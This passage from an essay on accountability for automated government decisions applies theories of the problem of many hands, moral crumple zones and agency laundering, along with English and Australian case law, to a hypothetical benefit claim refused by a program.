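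In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He argued that an individual official is responsible if her acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the views that all the blame belongs to whoever is at the top or that it belongs only to the organisation as a whole.

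This table applies his problem to Ms A's claim.

| Person | What they chose | What they could have changed | What they can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | The phrase "has lost the use of her home" | The wording, for future claims | What the payment was meant to achieve |
| Encoder | To define loss as damage or a bar on entering | The definition, before the program ran | Why the program checks for damage |
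| Authorising official | To approve the definition and let the program refuse claims alone | The definition, or whether an officer sees refusals | Why the agency thought the definition was safe |
| Data-entering caseworker | Which facts to look for and how to record them | The entries, and the result if she has an override | What she saw and what Ms A told her |
| Reviewer | How far to look beyond the entries | The refusal | Why the refusal should stand or not |

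Everyone in the table except the reviewer helped cause the refusal, and all of them might plead ignorance. The encoder had not thought of home oxygen, and the caseworker may not have known that Ms A used it. But ignorance is a poor excuse for the authorising official, whose job was to find out. Home oxygen is common enough that the official should have asked how the program would treat a flat that was sound but dangerous for its occupant. On these facts, the official seems more to blame than the encoder, who may have had no authority to send refusals to an officer, and much more to blame than the caseworker.

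The public may well blame the caseworker anyway, because her name is on the file. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of a technical system that the operator had limited control over. Her examples include the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

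This describes Ms A's caseworker well if she saw only a report on the building and could not override the result. Australia's aged care assessors were similarly exposed, since families met them but the algorithm set the funding. The description fits poorly if Ms A had phoned to say that her oxygen machine was off, and the caseworker could have changed the result but didn't bother. She would then deserve much of the blame, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse her too easily. In *Pintarich*, the taxpayer, not the operator, had to pay the bill, and Celantano's failure to read his letter helped the tax office win its case.

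Someone with more power can also use the system to avoid blame. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this *agency laundering* in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). A person launders her agency when she gives a task to a technology or process and lets it obscure her moral responsibility, so that others cannot hold her to account for the bad results. One of their examples is the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers.

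If Ms A complains and the authorising official replies that the system found no damage, the reply is true but omits that the official decided damage was what mattered. An official who keeps giving this reply to avoid further questions is laundering agency. It would not be laundering to say "I approved that definition because all our earlier claims were about fires and floods, and I was wrong", even though the refusal was just as harmful. The charge therefore concerns how people account for a decision, or arrange to avoid doing so, rather than how much harm the decision caused.

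Two organisations can also each say the other is responsible. SCHUFA, for example, argued that it had supplied only a credit score and that the bank had made the decision. If Ms A's agency bought its program, the supplier could say it built what the agency ordered, and the agency could say it trusted the supplier's expertise.

### Responsibility by control and by office

These cases suggest two principles. Under responsibility by control, which Thompson's criteria reflect, people answer for what they could have changed and had reason to foresee. Under responsibility by office, whoever holds an office answers for what the organisation does in that office's name, even if they took no part in it. Lord Greene's minister is responsible in this second sense.

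Responsibility by control is fairer for deciding whom to blame or punish, because it would be wrong to discipline a caseworker for a definition she had never seen. This approach also gives an encoder a reason to take care, because she cannot leave everything to the person who signs. But it works badly for Ms A, who would have to find out who wrote the definition, who approved it and what each of them knew before she could ask anyone for an explanation.

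Responsibility by office gives Ms A somebody to ask straight away. The office-holder can also repair the damage by paying her and changing the program. The weakness is that a chief executive can accept full responsibility for a million automated decisions without knowing anything about Ms A's decision or facing any consequences for it.

The principles are compatible if they are used for different purposes. The office-holder can owe Ms A an explanation and a remedy, while the agency decides who deserves blame by looking at who had control. This seems better than using one principle for both, provided the office-holder can get the explanation. For that, the encoder has to record why she chose the definition, and the caseworker has to record what Ms A told her.

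An agency might prefer to divide responsibility by stage, so that the encoder answers for the definition, the caseworker for the entries and the supplier for the arithmetic. The main objection is that nobody then answers for the whole determination. The supplier can show that the program ran correctly, the caseworker that the building was undamaged, and the encoder that her definition gave the right result in every earlier claim. The refusal can still be wrong, because none of them had the job of asking whether a woman who could not breathe in her flat had lost the use of it.

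The Australian benefit cancellations went wrong in much the same way. One department developed the change in the law, and another agency, Services Australia, paid and cancelled the benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had not consulted Services Australia enough while drafting the law, and that the department's own policy and operational teams had not consulted each other enough. Quality checks at both organisations missed the error. The Ombudsman's recommendations included a "placemat" for all staff at the start of drafting, setting out who must make sure that automated systems comply with administrative law.

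A list of duties like this is useful, but it needs an entry for the complete determination. Somebody should be able to see Ms A's whole file, find out why the program uses its definition, and replace the result. The reviewer in the table comes closest, but usually sees the claim only after a refusal, and only if the claimant asks.

### What a court can ask

A court that reviews a determination mostly applies responsibility by office, because the case is against the public authority rather than the encoder or the caseworker. The authority cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Australia's Attorney-General's Department accepts that administrative law imposes the same requirements whether a person or a program makes a decision. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* covers the grounds on which judges in England might review an automated decision.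 It compares judicial review to refereeing, since judges step in when an authority breaks a legal rule and not merely because they would have decided differently.

Judges can ask for reasons, though English law does not require them for every decision. In a case about prisoners in segregation, the UK Supreme Court required genuine and meaningful disclosure of the reasons, and held that general statements about a prisoner's behaviour or risk were not enough. Williams infers that an authority could not use an opaque system when a person's liberty was at stake. She also cites a case from Houston, Texas, where a school district could dismiss teachers using scores from a private company's algorithm, which the teachers had no meaningful way to check. A judge let their claim go to trial, and the district settled and stopped using the scores. A benefit of 1,200 matters less than liberty or a career,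 but Ms A's life could depend on it.

A court can also decide whether the authority understood the conditions of its power. Williams argues that automation may leave officials less freedom to interpret those conditions. Because an encoder has to write a definition down, a judge can see that the program checks only for damage and barred entry, and ask whether that is what the law means.

This is harder with a program that learns from past cases. Williams illustrates the problem with a system that tries to pick out pictures of suns from a mixture of suns and lightning bolts. If her numbers were applied to benefits, 14 of 23 claimants would be in exceptional hardship, and the program would select 7 claimants for payment, 4 of whom were in exceptional hardship.

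- It classified 10 of the 23 claims correctly, so its accuracy is 43 per cent.
- It found 4 of the 14 people in hardship, so its sensitivity is 29 per cent.
- Of the 7 people it selected, 4 were in hardship, so its precision is 57 per cent.

A finance ministry might care most about precision, because it measures how much of the money goes to the right people. Sensitivity matters more to Ms A, who could be one of the ten people in hardship whom the program missed. English law lets an authority choose how to apply a vague condition within a reasonable range, but Williams notes that judges have not yet said which of these measures would count as reasonable. To do so, they would have to make another evaluative judgment about which kind of mistake is worse.

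Judges can ask what the authority took into account. A program trained on data may rely on facts that merely correlate with the outcome. Williams gives the example of a marketing company that found HP Sauce to be the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. A program might use purchases of the sauce to predict quite accurately how someone voted, but no official could defend a decision on that basis. If Ms A's agency used a program that gave weight to her postcode, a court could ask what her postcode had to do with losing the use of her home.

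The rule against fettering lets a court ask whether anyone was free to depart from the program's result. English judges accepted the formulas that councils used to allocate money for disabled people's care partly because they were "only a starting point". Williams thinks decision makers will struggle to justify following an algorithm without further consideration, unless legislation requires it. She adds that the rule is less strict than it sounds, because courts have sometimes let human officials apply a policy almost automatically.

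Having a person check the result may not excuse an authority from investigating the system that produced it. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the police scanned crowds with facial recognition software, and at least two people, including a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The Court of Appeal did not think this remedied the force's failure to investigate whether the software was biased by race or sex, and noted that people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that the force could not delegate its legal duty to consider equality. Williams takes this to mean that authorities may have to investigate a system, or even help to design it, before they buy it.

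The ruling rested on a specific duty under equality law, so it does not establish that a human check is always worthless. For Ms A, a check could matter a great deal if the person doing it read about her oxygen. But an agency could not defend a bad definition simply by showing that an officer had clicked "approve".

Finally, a court can hold a result irrational even though the program applied its rules exactly. *A Judge Over Your Mechanical Shoulder* (Hall, 2022) examines the *Johnson* case about universal credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly earnings. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, some employers paid wages slightly early or late, so the system could count two months' wages in one period and none in another. DWP argued that fixing this would require continual manual corrections or a "complete rebuild" of the calculator. The Court of Appeal still unanimously held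 the result irrational. The woman in Ms A's scheme whose late wages put her over the limit of 450 could make a similar argument.

A court that found for Ms A would usually cancel the refusal and tell the agency to decide again, without identifying which official was to blame. If the agency then corrected its definition, the ruling would also help people who had never complained. Hall argues that automation is changing how judicial review affects agencies, but leaves the question of whether automation makes review more effective to later research.
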